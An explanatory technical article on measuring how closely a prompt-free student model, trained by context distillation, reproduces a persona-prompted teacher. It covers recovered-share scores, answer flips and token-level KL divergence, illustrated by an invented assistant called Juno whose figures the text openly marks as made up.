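# Measuring Behavioral Equivalence Between a Persona-Prompted Teacher and Its Prompt-Free Student

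## What is being compared, and what counts as a match

An operator can give a language model a character by writing a description, called a persona prompt, that the model reads before every conversation, or a developer can train the model further until it behaves that way without the prompt. Developers often combine the two by running the model with the persona prompt and training a copy to respond the same way without it. The model running with the prompt is the teacher, and the copy running without it is the student. Measuring behavioral equivalence means finding out how closely the student behaves like the teacher, on which inputs, and by which metric.

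Whether two models count as equivalent depends heavily on the measure. They can joke equally often but tell different jokes, or respond alike to nearly every message but differ on the few that most worried the prompt's author.

### Prompts, probabilities and weights

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has 50,000 or more entries. Software then draws one token at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. This process is called sampling, and the reply it produces is called a rollout. Two rollouts from the same model on the same question usually differ, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and near 0 it picks the most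 probable token almost every time.

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. So for each message, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible replies, which is the fullest description of the model's behavior on that message. Nobody can write out the whole distribution, so evaluators see only samples from it or the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in particular texts.

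A system prompt is text that the operator places before the user's first message, usually hidden from the user. In the simplest case, the model conditions on it as it does on any other text, which shifts the probabilities of all later tokens. Suppose the prompt names the assistant Juno. If a user asks for the assistant's name and the reply so far is "I'm", the token "Juno" might have a probability of 0.95 with the prompt and close to zero without it.

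Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training on which its behavior depends. It continues training on a smaller set of examples to make the desired tokens more probable. The effect is present in every conversation, but an operator cannot read it from the weights the way anyone can read a prompt.

### Context distillation

The technique for moving a prompt's effect into the weights comes from researchers at the AI company Anthropic. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wanted the effect of a 4,600-word prompt without its length. The prompt contained 14 fictional conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. Fine-tuning on this text would teach the model to predict text like the prompt, whereas prompting makes the model continue from it. For example, a model prompted with the numbers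 from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, but fine-tuning on the same list would not lead a model to start at 64.

Their alternative, context distillation, went as follows.

1. They took passages of ordinary text, half from the general data that language models first learn from and half from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.
2. They put the prompt in front of each passage, ran their largest model over it, and stored the 50 highest next-token probabilities at every position.
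3. They ran the student over the same passage with no prompt.
4. They adjusted the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the stored ones, with all tokens outside the top 50 lumped into one category.

The quantity that training reduces, the loss, is

$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here $X$ is the passage, $C$ the prompt, $p_0$ the initial model and $p_\theta$ the student with weights $\theta$. $D_{KL}$ is the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as the student assigns low probability to tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability. Only the teacher is given the prompt, so the student can reduce the loss only by behaving as if it had been given the prompt too. The trained student performed about as well as the prompted model on many of the evaluations, but not all. Contractors who compared the two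 in conversation preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues treat as weak evidence that the student is somewhat worse.

Two groups extended the idea in 2022. Choi, Jo and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Injection* (a phrase that now usually means an attack on a model), applied it to personas among other prompts. They trained a generator to write user messages suited to a given prompt, then gave those messages to a teacher with the prompt and a student without it. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, stated the general principle. Unlike in older forms of distillation, the teacher and student start with the same weights and differ only in their input. In one of their experiments, the student received the raw input of each task without the instructions. Its score for word overlap with reference answers rose from 9.0 before distillation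 to 34.7 after, compared with 43.4 for the teacher, and it used about 11 times fewer tokens at run time.

The text on which training compared the two models also changed. Askell and colleagues used existing documents, while Snell and colleagues trained the student on replies written by the teacher, which became the common method. *Prompt Baking* (Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) used this method and found that the prompt's effect appears gradually. With a prompt that told the model to be always sad, the negative sentiment of the student's replies rose smoothly during training from the unprompted level to the prompted one, so a developer who stops early gets a partial copy. *Prompt Distillation*, a documentation page from Thinking Machines, an AI company that offers fine-tuning tools, describes the same two stages. The teacher answers a set of queries with the prompt, and the student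 learns to predict those answers from the queries alone.

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained students on 11 personas, one of them humorous. For each persona, they put about ten first-person statements of character in the teacher's system prompt. They trained the student to make the teacher's replies more probable relative to the student's own unprompted replies, then trained it on text in which it described itself and conversed with itself.

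Except for the stage in which Maiya and colleagues' student learned from its own writing, all of this is off-policy training, in which the student learns the teacher's behavior from text the student did not write. In use, the student must continue its own text, and an odd choice early in a reply can lead to a context that training never covered. On-policy training addresses this by having the student write the replies it is trained on. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) sample a reply from the student without the prompt, compute the prompted teacher's next-token probabilities at each position, and train the student to move toward them. *OSPD* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the on-policy approach to role-playing characters, but its student is not entirely prompt-free, because it gets a summary of about 100 tokens where the teacher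 gets a profile of about 2,000.

Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, write both kinds of training as one loss:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{gen}}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, C, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

For a user message $x$ and a reply $y$, the formula averages the divergence $D$ between teacher $\pi_T$ and student $\pi_\theta$ over every position $t$, given the tokens before it. Only $\pi_{gen}$, the model that writes the reply, varies. Training is off-policy when the teacher writes the reply and on-policy when the student does.

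In their tests on facts from Wikipedia, off-policy training reached 78% accuracy with about a fifth of the training tokens, but on-policy training ended with higher accuracy. Their explanation is that a student without the context soon drifts into generic text, and the teacher, reading this text, mostly agrees with how the student continues it. On chemistry questions, the two models disagreed 3.3 times as much in the first quarter of a student-written reply as in the last quarter. The measured gap between the same two models therefore depends on whose text they are reading.

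### Why operators remove the prompt

The usual reason for removing the prompt is to save computation, since a model has to process its prompt as well as the conversation. The saving depends on the prompt's length. Choi and colleagues report a reduction of up to 280 times, but they extrapolated that figure to a prompt of more than 14,000 tokens. The persona descriptions in their dialogue data averaged 60 tokens, so the saving there can only be small. Servers can also store a processed prompt and reuse it, which further weakens the case for removing it.

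The prompt also takes up context space, which is the limited amount of text a model can process at once. In Askell and colleagues' case, the limit was 8,192 tokens, and the prompt left about 1,500 free. Current models have far more room, but a long character file still leaves less of it for documents and conversation history.

Persistence may be the better reason for putting a persona in the model's weights. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) followed prompted characters through long dialogues and found that their knowledge, style and in-character consistency all declined, even though the dialogues were well within the models' context limits. Bhargava and colleagues report that moving the persona into the weights reduces this decline. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *When Context Returns* that a prompt in use may also expose sensitive instructions to users.

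An operator who removes the prompt gives up a text that people could read, check and edit, and has to test the student to find out what replaced it. There are good reasons to expect the student to differ from the teacher. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, distilled image classifiers into students with the same architecture, and a large discrepancy often remained although a perfect match was possible in principle. Training can also change behavior that nobody meant to change. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code, and its continuations of Wikipedia passages changed enough for a statistical test to detect.

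### An invented example: Juno and four students

Juno is an invented assistant, and all the numbers in this example are invented too. Its persona prompt contains three instructions: use dry humor, give its name when a user asks, and drop all humor when a user is in distress. (Real prompts can differ on the last point. Maiya and colleagues' humorous persona, for example, looks for ways to bring levity even into serious topics.) Ordinary requests make up 95% of Juno's traffic, questions about its identity make up 4%, and messages from distressed users make up 1%.

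A developer distills the prompt into four students in separate runs. Student A is faithful. Student B never gives the persona's name and describes itself as an AI assistant. Student C jokes with distressed users as it does with everyone else. Student D correctly drops its humor for distressed users but jokes too much with everyone else. The unprompted base is the model all four students started from, run without the prompt.

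| Model | Jokes, ordinary requests | Gives name when asked | Jokes, distressed users | Jokes, all traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 60% | 100% | 0% | 59.4% |
| Student A | 60% | 100% | 0% | 59.4% |
| Student B | 60% | 0% | 0% | 59.4% |
| Student C | 60% | 100% | 60% | 60.0% |
| Student D | 90% | 100% | 0% | 89.1% |
| Unprompted base | 4% | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |

The percentages are shares of replies, and each model jokes as often in answer to identity questions as to ordinary requests.

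### Three senses of a match

The strictest sense is a distribution match, in which the student gives each possible reply to every input the same probability as the teacher does. Gao and colleagues use this sense to check whether a company that serves a model over the internet is serving the model it names. A trait match requires only that the student's replies show each trait as often as the teacher's do. A decision match requires only that the student do what the teacher does in the cases for which the author wrote a rule. For Juno, that means giving the name and dropping the jokes.

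A distribution match guarantees the other two. Humor and giving a name are both properties of a reply, so if each reply has the same probability under both models, each property is equally frequent too. The other two matches can hold without a distribution match. Suppose a user asks Juno for the boiling point of water, and the teacher has five possible replies, each with a probability of 20%. Three contain different dry jokes and two are plain. A student has learned only one of the jokes and one of the plain replies, and uses them 60% and 40% of the time, so its joke rate matches the teacher's exactly. Suppose it also makes every decision correctly, giving its name when asked and never joking with distressed users. This student still never produces replies that make up 60% of the teacher's output, and a regular user will soon tire of hearing the same joke.

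A student can also match the teacher's decisions without matching its traits, or the reverse. Student D follows both of the prompt's rules but jokes 50% more often than the teacher. Student C has nearly the teacher's joke rate over all traffic, 60.0% against 59.4%, but breaks the most important rule. An evaluator who computes the joke rate for distressed users separately will see the difference, so whether C has a trait match depends on how finely the evaluator divides the inputs. Gao and colleagues make a related point about their tests. A test that uses only a coarse feature, such as whether an answer is correct, can give a distance of zero between two models with different distributions.

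Only an exact match between distributions guarantees equivalent behavior, and no real student achieves one. Total variation, a common measure of the distance between distributions, is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability and ranges from 0 to 1. If C's replies differ from the teacher's only for distressed users, its average distance over Juno's traffic cannot exceed 0.01, however badly it treats them. Yet the harmless student with the one joke about boiling water has a distance of 0.6 on that question.

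### Fidelity, quality and two reference points

Fidelity is how closely the student's behavior matches the teacher's, and quality is how good the student's behavior is. If users like Student D's extra jokes, the jokes raise D's quality but lower its fidelity. If the teacher converts ounces to grams incorrectly, a faithful student makes the same mistake.

A student can perform better than its teacher while matching it less closely. Stanton and colleagues found that a student with its teacher's own architecture could end up more accurate than the teacher, and pointed out that this is possible only when distillation has failed to produce a match. As they enlarged the training set, fidelity rose and accuracy fell. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between a student's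 agreement with its teacher and its performance, and some of Ye and colleagues' students outscore their own prompted teachers. The same conflict arises with persistence if the teacher's character fades over a long conversation and the student's does not, because the student then plays Juno better but copies the teacher less faithfully.

An operator may reasonably prefer the better Juno to the more faithful one. But fidelity is the right target when people have already tested and approved the teacher, because their approval applies to the student only to the extent that it behaves like the teacher.

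A fidelity score is hard to interpret on its own. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three independently trained classifiers that are right 55%, 75% and 95% of the time. The weakest can agree with the strongest on at most 60% of cases, while the middle one must agree with it on at least 70%. Since none was distilled from another, the higher agreement reflects only accuracy. For a persona, the unprompted base serves as the control because it shows how much agreement existed before distillation. Juno's base never jokes with distressed users, so it already matches the teacher there. The same behavior in students A, B and D is therefore not evidence that distillation worked, and C has become worse than the model it started from.

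The other reference point is the teacher compared with itself. The score a metric gives when comparing two samples from the teacher is the noise floor. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show how easily an evaluator can go wrong without a baseline. Changing the patient's gender in a set of medical questions changed a model's answer in 14.9% of cases, but paraphrasing the questions changed it in 14.1%, so the first figure alone is little evidence of bias. In another experiment, they also sampled repeatedly from unchanged prompts to see how much answers vary through randomness alone. Gao and colleagues build a similar baseline into their test by repeatedly drawing both samples from the reference model, which shows what scores to expect when there is no difference.

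For Juno the floor is easy to work out. If an evaluator draws 500 replies from the teacher and then another 500, the difference between the two joke rates has a standard deviation of about 3.1 percentage points. Student C's overall rate differs from the teacher's by 0.6 points, far too little to see in samples of that size. (A metric that compares next-token probabilities directly, with both runs reading the same text, has a floor close to zero.)

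Behavioral equivalence means that student and teacher differ by less than a stated margin, on stated inputs, by a stated metric. A gap below the noise floor is not enough to establish this, because with few enough samples almost any two models will look alike. The evaluator has to fix the margin in advance, and one margin will rarely suit every behavior. A difference of five points either way in Juno's joke rate on ordinary requests would probably bother nobody, but with distressed users the tolerable joke rate is close to zero. The evaluation distribution, meaning the inputs and their proportions, needs as much thought as the margin. A random draw of 500 requests from Juno's traffic contains about five from distressed users, and a student that jokes with none of the five could still, at the 95% confidence level, be joking with as many as 45% of such users.

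## Task scores and the share of the prompt's effect that is recovered

Developers most often check a distilled student with a task score. They choose a task with an answer key, such as multiple-choice medical questions, and test the unprompted base model, the teacher and the student on it. If the prompt raises accuracy from 60% to 70% and the student reaches 68% without it, training appears to have moved most of the prompt's effect into the student's weights. The check takes little compute and doesn't require access to the models' probabilities. However, it compares only total scores, and two models can get the same total while answering individual questions differently.

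### One number from three scores

Choi and colleagues proposed a formula for the share of the prompt's effect that the student recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\max(0,\ s_{\text{student}} - s_{\text{base}})}{s_{\text{teacher}} - s_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $s$ is a model's score on the task. The recovered share is 0 for a student no better than the base and 1 for a student that equals the teacher, whatever units the task uses.

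One of their tasks used 100 dialogues from PERSONA-CHAT, a collection in which crowdworkers chatted in character, each working from a five-sentence persona. The metric was perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each token of a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model predicts the text about as well as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens at every step, so lower is better. Perplexity was 11.01 without the persona, 8.83 with it and 9.82 after distillation. Since lower is better, both differences change sign:

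$$\frac{11.01 - 9.82}{11.01 - 8.83} = \frac{1.19}{2.18} = 0.546$$

The student recovered a little over half of the prompt's effect. Training directly on the persona text, without a teacher, recovered at most 0.183 of it, so distillation helped.

The figure of 0.546 is less reliable than it looks. Crowdworkers wrote the text being predicted, so the score measures how well the student predicts their lines, and it could improve for reasons unrelated to the teacher. The result also depends on the scale, since the same three measurements give 0.518 with the logarithm of perplexity, an equally reasonable choice. Finally, the two endpoints came from separate training runs. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model on dialogues with the persona descriptions and another on dialogues without them, then distilled into the second. The gap of 2.18 therefore combines the effect of the prompt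 with any other differences between the runs.

### Small gaps and mixed behaviors

Dividing by the prompt's effect makes small differences in accuracy look large when that effect is small. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Choi and colleagues' model scored 64.2% without the instructions and 67.9% with them. Their three training methods reached 64.5%, 67.7% and 68.2%. These accuracies are within four points of one another, but the shares recovered are 0.081, 0.946 and 1.08, which make the first method look like a failure, the second a near-perfect copy and the third better than the prompted model.

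Sampling error alone can produce swings of this size. On a test of 500 questions, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about two points. If the errors in the two scores are independent, a true gap of 3.7 points can easily be measured as 1 or 7, which changes the share. The uncertainty is usually smaller when both models answer the same questions. An evaluator who reports a share should also report the three scores.

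With a persona prompt, the teacher and the base model should score about the same on most benchmarks, because a prompt for dry humor, for example, isn't written to improve reading comprehension. Choi and colleagues apply their formula only where the prompt raises the score, since they see no reason to distill a prompt that lowers it. That is sensible for task instructions, but an operator may want Juno's character even if it lowers accuracy by a point or two.

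The formula also sets negative values to zero. If the base scores 60% and the teacher 70%, a student that has fallen to 45% gets the same 0 as one that has stayed at 60%.

A developer can avoid the small gap by writing a test of the persona itself, but the share can still mislead if the test mixes behaviors. Suppose Juno's developer tests its two rules with 50 messages in the proportions of its traffic: 40 questions about its name and 10 messages from distressed users. The teacher passes all 50. The base never gives the name and never jokes with distressed users, so it passes 10. Student B also passes 10, for a share of 0. Student C gives its name 40 times and jokes with 6 of the 10 distressed users, so it passes 44, and its share is (44 − 10)/(50 − 10) = 0.85. C's success with the name gives it a high share even though it does worse than the base with distressed users, where a mistake does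 the most harm.

### Students that outscore their teachers

The formula has no upper limit, and recent students often score above 1. Ye and colleagues distilled two system prompts that earlier researchers had optimized for particular tasks. The medical prompt asks for accurate, well-reasoned answers, and its test used multiple-choice medical questions. The safety prompt gives five guidelines for analyzing statements, and its test used yes-or-no questions about whether texts were offensive or hateful. Each test had 500 items. The students trained for 50 steps on other items from the same datasets, using the teacher's answers and explanations rather than the answer key. Each student was the same size as its teacher.

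In the table, the first four columns of numbers are accuracies in percent, and the last two are calculated from those accuracies with Choi and colleagues' formula. "Off-policy" is ordinary context distillation, and "on-policy" is Ye and colleagues' method.

| Task and model | No prompt | Teacher | Student, off-policy | Student, on-policy | Share, off-policy | Share, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
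| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 | 179% | 218% |
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 | 166% | 241% |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 | 195% | 256% |
| Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 | 141% | 193% |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 136% | 135% |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 | 219% | 250% |

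All 12 students scored higher than their teachers. The prompt had its largest effect on Llama-3.2-3B in the safety task, where it added 38.8 points and the students gained more than 50 points over the base. That row still has the lowest shares in the table, but only because the students' gains are divided by this large prompt effect.

Part of the excess comes from how Ye and colleagues chose their students. They saved a copy of the model every two steps and reported the average accuracy of the three copies that scored best on the test set. This favors the student, since the base and the teacher each had only one version to score. It could account for much of a two-point lead, but not for the off-policy student's 13.8-point lead over its teacher on the safety task with Llama-3.2-3B.

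That student probably learned things that the prompt does not contain. Without the prompt, the model scored 30.7% on yes-or-no questions, well below the 50% expected from random guessing, so it may often have failed to give a usable answer. Fifty training steps on the same kind of question would help with that, whether or not the student absorbed the five guidelines. Ye and colleagues point out that, in their experiments on mathematics and games, the student is trained on data that the prompted model never received.

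Another experiment suggests that the prompt's content can matter little. In *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026), students learned mathematics on-policy from a teacher whose context held either the correct solution to the problem or something else, such as a solution to a different problem. Scores on competition problems rose substantially either way, and in some settings solutions to different problems worked better than the correct ones. The same control could be used for a prompt like Ye and colleagues' safety guidelines. If a student gains as much from a teacher with an unrelated prompt as from a teacher with the guidelines, the gain is not evidence that the student learned the guidelines.

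### Why a better score rules out equivalence

Stanton and colleagues pointed out that a student that reliably beats its teacher has failed to match it, because identical models would have the same expected score. The 13.8-point lead means that exactly one of the two models is right on at least 69 of the 500 items, and that the total variation distance between their replies averages at least 0.138 over the task. A share of 136% is therefore a good result if the goal is accurate judgments about hateful text, but not if the goal is to copy the teacher.

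Developers of these methods mostly want higher task scores. *UniSD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a student that averaged 73.3% over six benchmarks with no added context, compared with 69.0% for the original model with the best prompt tested. The paper rightly presents this as an advantage of distillation over prompting. But the original model scored 67.9% with no added context, so the prompt gained 1.1 points and the student gained 5.4. Choi and colleagues' formula would therefore give a share of 491%, which makes no sense as a measure of copying.

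Equal task scores are weak evidence that a student behaves like its teacher. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, calls the inference from equal scores to equal capabilities the retention assumption. For a student $S$ and teacher $T$, $m(S) \approx m(T)$ on the main metric $m$ does not imply $c_i(S) \approx c_i(T)$ for some other capability $c_i$, such as knowing when to refuse. Wang cites a test of distilled code models that changed the inputs in ways that should not have affected the answers. The test found behavioral discrepancies of up to 62% that accuracy did not reveal. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) adds that distillation can alter a model's social biases in ways that standard performance metrics do not show.

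Ye and colleagues' results contain a smaller version of this gap. To check for side effects, they also ran their mathematics and game students on IF-Eval, a test of instruction following, but they give no IF-Eval scores for the teachers. One game-playing student scored 65.4%, compared with 67.3% for the base model. The teacher, with pages of game advice in its context, might also have scored lower than the base, so we can't tell whether the student's drop matches the teacher's behavior or departs from it.

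### Fidelity and accuracy since 2021

Stanton and colleagues (2021) measured fidelity in image classifiers by top-1 agreement, the share of test items on which the student's most probable label matches the teacher's. A small network trained on handwritten digits agreed with its teacher on over 99% of items. A larger one trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, agreed with its teacher on less than 80%, even with extra training images.

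They traced much of the failure to optimization, meaning that training did not find the weights that would have matched the teacher. Agreement rose to nearly 100% when they started the student close enough to the teacher's final weights, but starting it from the teacher's initial weights was no better than a random start. A prompt-free student starts from the teacher's exact weights, but this is not necessarily the favorable case, because those weights produce the teacher's behavior only when the prompt is present. Nobody knows in advance which weights, if any, would produce it without the prompt.

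When teacher and student were the same size, copying the teacher more closely made the student less accurate. Closer copying tended to improve accuracy when the teacher was an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged, because the ensemble was much more accurate than any single student. Most persona distillation resembles the same-size case.

Stanton and colleagues also controlled for agreement that comes from competence alone. They trained a second student in the same way from another, independently trained teacher, then measured how often it agreed with the first teacher. These control students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as the students trained to copy it did. For Juno, the developer could distill a second student from some other persona, using the same questions. If both students agree with Juno on 78% of a set of trivia questions, that agreement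 comes from the shared starting model and is not evidence that the first student learned the persona.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, extended these controls to more than 4,000 trained models. One of their control students learned from a fake teacher that gave every answer the same probability, and so carried no information. It often improved in accuracy more than the students of real teachers did. Where real copying did take place, they split the test items by whether the teacher was right:

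$$\Delta_{\text{correct}} = A_{\text{correct}}(S,T) - A_{\text{correct}}(B,T), \qquad \Delta_{\text{incorrect}} = A_{\text{incorrect}}(S,T) - A_{\text{incorrect}}(B,T)$$

$A$ is the rate at which the student $S$ or the control $B$ agrees with the teacher $T$. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that agreement often increased more on the teacher's mistakes, which they see as a safety concern because distillation may amplify a teacher's errors. Some of the difference could be a ceiling effect, since a competent control already agrees with the teacher on most of the items that the teacher gets right, leaving little room for an increase. Separating the teacher's right and wrong answers is still useful to an evaluator, because two models can reach a right answer independently, while a shared and unusual mistake is much better evidence of copying. Their language experiments used only very small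 models trained on Shakespeare, so the size of the effect in a modern assistant is unknown.

*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* also found a weak link between accuracy and agreement in larger language models, with students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. On two sets of arithmetic problems, the correlation was clearly negative (−0.63 and −0.37). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the correlation between accuracy and how similarly the student and teacher worded their reasoning was 0.01.

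*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a strong positive correlation between fidelity and the gains from distillation when the training set is small, although fidelity never reached 100%. Copying the teacher can therefore be the reason a student improves, but a higher score alone does not show that it was the reason in a given case.

### Flips

Top-1 agreement compares models item by item, and evaluators can do the same with any benchmark that has an answer key. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure called flips for compressed language models, which store their weights with less precision to save memory. A flip is an item that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

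Suppose two models each score 80 out of 100. If they miss the same 20 items, there are no flips. If their mistakes do not overlap at all, each model misses 20 items that the other gets right, and there are 40 flips. Two unrelated models whose mistakes were independent would share about 4 of them and flip on about 32 items. More generally, if the models get $a$ and $b$ items right out of $n$, then

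$$|a - b| \ \le\ \text{flips}\ \le\ \min(a + b,\ 2n - a - b)$$

The difference between two scores gives only the lower bound, which is zero when the scores are equal.

Dutta and colleagues found that the flips were often far above that bound. Across six compression schemes and seven tasks, accuracy stayed within about 2% of the original, while as many as 13.6% of answers flipped. Gains and losses nearly balanced, even though a four-option question has three wrong options and only one right one. The paper's explanation is that models are less certain when they are wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more often. For the largest Llama 2 model on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, the most probable option led the runner-up by an average of 0.758 in probability when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. In one compressed version, 5.0% of the right answers changed,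 compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones.

At those rates, a model that gets 600 of 1,000 questions right would change 30 of those answers to wrong ones. It would also change about 53 of its 400 wrong answers, and if a third of those changed to the right option, it would gain about 18 correct answers. Accuracy would fall by 1.2 points, while 48 answers would switch between right and wrong.

Flips leave out items on which both models are wrong but choose different options. Including them raised Dutta and colleagues' counts by another 20% to 40% on multiple-choice tasks. They argue that users may care less about such changes. An evaluator of fidelity should count them, because a student that replaces the teacher's mistake with a new one has not copied the teacher. (Flips also track KL divergence closely in their data.)

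Flips matter only if they predict how the model behaves elsewhere, and some evidence suggests they do. When GPT-4 graded open-ended conversations, it scored all six compressed versions of the largest Llama 2 model between 6.80 and 7.23 out of 10, below the original's 7.43. Dutta and colleagues still describe flips as only a warning sign, which may not lead to visible damage in use.

Flips also have a noise floor, which can be high. For example, if a teacher is certain of the right answer on 60 out of 100 questions and has an even chance on the other 40, it scores 80 on average, and two runs of it will flip on about 20 items. Choosing the most probable answer every time removes most of this noise, but not all. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small decision models, describes earlier work that counts only the flips beyond those caused by restarting the software or by changing how it batches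 requests.

With repeated runs, an evaluator can also check whether the same items keep changing. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how irrelevant text in the prompt changes benchmark answers. It split the measurements randomly into halves and correlated the changes on each question in one half with those in the other. The correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.90 across eight models and four benchmarks, with 0.62 for GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Many of the changes were therefore repeatable effects of the added text. A persona prompt is also irrelevant to an algebra question, so the teacher may have its own pattern of changed answers relative to the base model. A faithful student should reproduce that pattern, including the questions that the persona makes the teacher get wrong.

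### Students B and C on an ordinary benchmark

Suppose Juno's developer tests the models on 1,000 multiple-choice science questions. The base gets 720 right and the teacher gets 716, because the persona interferes slightly with its answers. The share recovered is useless here, since the prompt lowered the score. The developer looks at flips instead and finds that Students B and C give the same answer as the teacher on every question, so each also gets 716 right.

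Both students pass because no science question asks for the assistant's name and none comes from a user in distress. Student A also passes, but for a better reason. Student D may pass too, since the answer key covers only the option chosen and not the jokes around it. Another 10,000 science questions would make the comparison more precise but would not distinguish the four students from one another.

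## Token-level KL divergence on held-out prompts

KL divergence compares the probabilities that two models give to every token of a reply, so it can detect differences that an answer key doesn't cover, such as in the jokes around an answer or the word that follows "I'm". Context distillation usually trains the student to reduce this quantity, so developers often already have the software to compute it. However, the evaluator needs both models' next-token probabilities, which many commercial services provide for only a few tokens or not at all.

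### From prompts to one number

The computation has five steps.

1. Choose user messages that the distillation did not use. These held-out prompts often come from the same source as the training prompts, so they reveal memorization better than they reveal trouble with new kinds of input.
2. Sample a reply to each message from one of the two models.
3. Run both models over the finished reply. The teacher reads the persona prompt, the message and the reply, while the student reads only the message and the reply. Neither model writes anything at this stage.
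4. At each position in the reply, compute the divergence between the two next-token distributions.
5. Average over the positions in each reply, then over the replies.

The calculation uses natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat. If the teacher generated the replies and its probabilities weight the log ratios, a mean of 0.05 nats means that the teacher's tokens are typically about 5% less probable under the student than under the teacher. Computing the same divergence for the unprompted base model shows how much the distillation had to remove.

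The evaluator should compute the divergence from the full next-token distributions, even if the deployed model samples only from its most probable tokens. Truncation sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero, and a divergence weighted by the teacher's probabilities is infinite wherever the student assigns zero probability to a token that the teacher could produce.

Both models must also split text into the same tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on training language models, calls per-token KL meaningless when the tokenizers differ, because the two distributions cover different vocabularies. One model might write "Juno" as a single token and another as "Jun" followed by "o". A student that starts from the teacher's weights has the teacher's tokenizer, but a smaller student from another model family may not. Such a pair can still be compared by the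 probability each model assigns to whole texts. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) divides the KL divergence by the length of the text in bytes, so 1,000 nats over texts averaging 972 bytes becomes about 1.03 nats per byte. This gives an overall distance but doesn't show which tokens account for it.

Even with a shared tokenizer, the positions can slip out of line. *What Broke & Why* warns that if the models use different chat templates, meaning the markers that separate the turns of a conversation, the software compares mismatched positions without reporting an error. In a persona comparison the inputs differ on purpose, so the evaluator has to check that the reply tokens line up and that the persona prompt is the only difference before them. (Some templates insert a default system message when the operator supplies none, which would give the supposedly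 prompt-free student a prompt of its own.)

The result also depends on the direction of the divergence, whose replies are used to compare the models, whether the divergence is averaged or summed over the tokens in each reply, and how much of the vocabulary the calculation includes.

### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence isn't symmetric. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, define the two directions at a single position as

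$$D_{forward} = \sum_{v}\pi_T(v)\ln\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)}, \qquad D_{reverse} = \sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v)\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

Here $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_\theta$ is the student, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, while reverse KL uses the student's.

Suppose a user asks Juno its name and the reply so far is "I'm". The teacher gives "Juno" a probability of 0.9 and a generic word 0.1, since it sometimes writes "I'm an assistant called Juno". Student B gives "Juno" 0.001 and the generic word 0.999. Then

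$$D_{forward} = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.001} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.999} \approx 6.12 - 0.23 = 5.89$$

$$D_{reverse} = 0.001\ln\frac{0.001}{0.9} + 0.999\ln\frac{0.999}{0.1} \approx -0.01 + 2.30 = 2.29$$

If B's probability for the name falls to one in a million, forward KL roughly doubles, to 12.1 nats, while reverse KL stays at 2.3. A token that the student almost never produces adds almost nothing to reverse KL. Nearly all of it comes from the student's surplus of generic words, and because the teacher gives those words a tenth of its probability, reverse KL can't exceed ln 10, or 2.3 nats.

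Student C has the opposite fault, since it adds something the teacher avoids. Suppose that, at the point where a joke could begin in a reply to a distressed user, the teacher starts one with probability 0.001 and C does so with probability 0.6.

| Fault | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student B omits the name | 0.9 | 0.001 | 5.9 | 2.3 |
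| Student C adds a joke | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3.5 |

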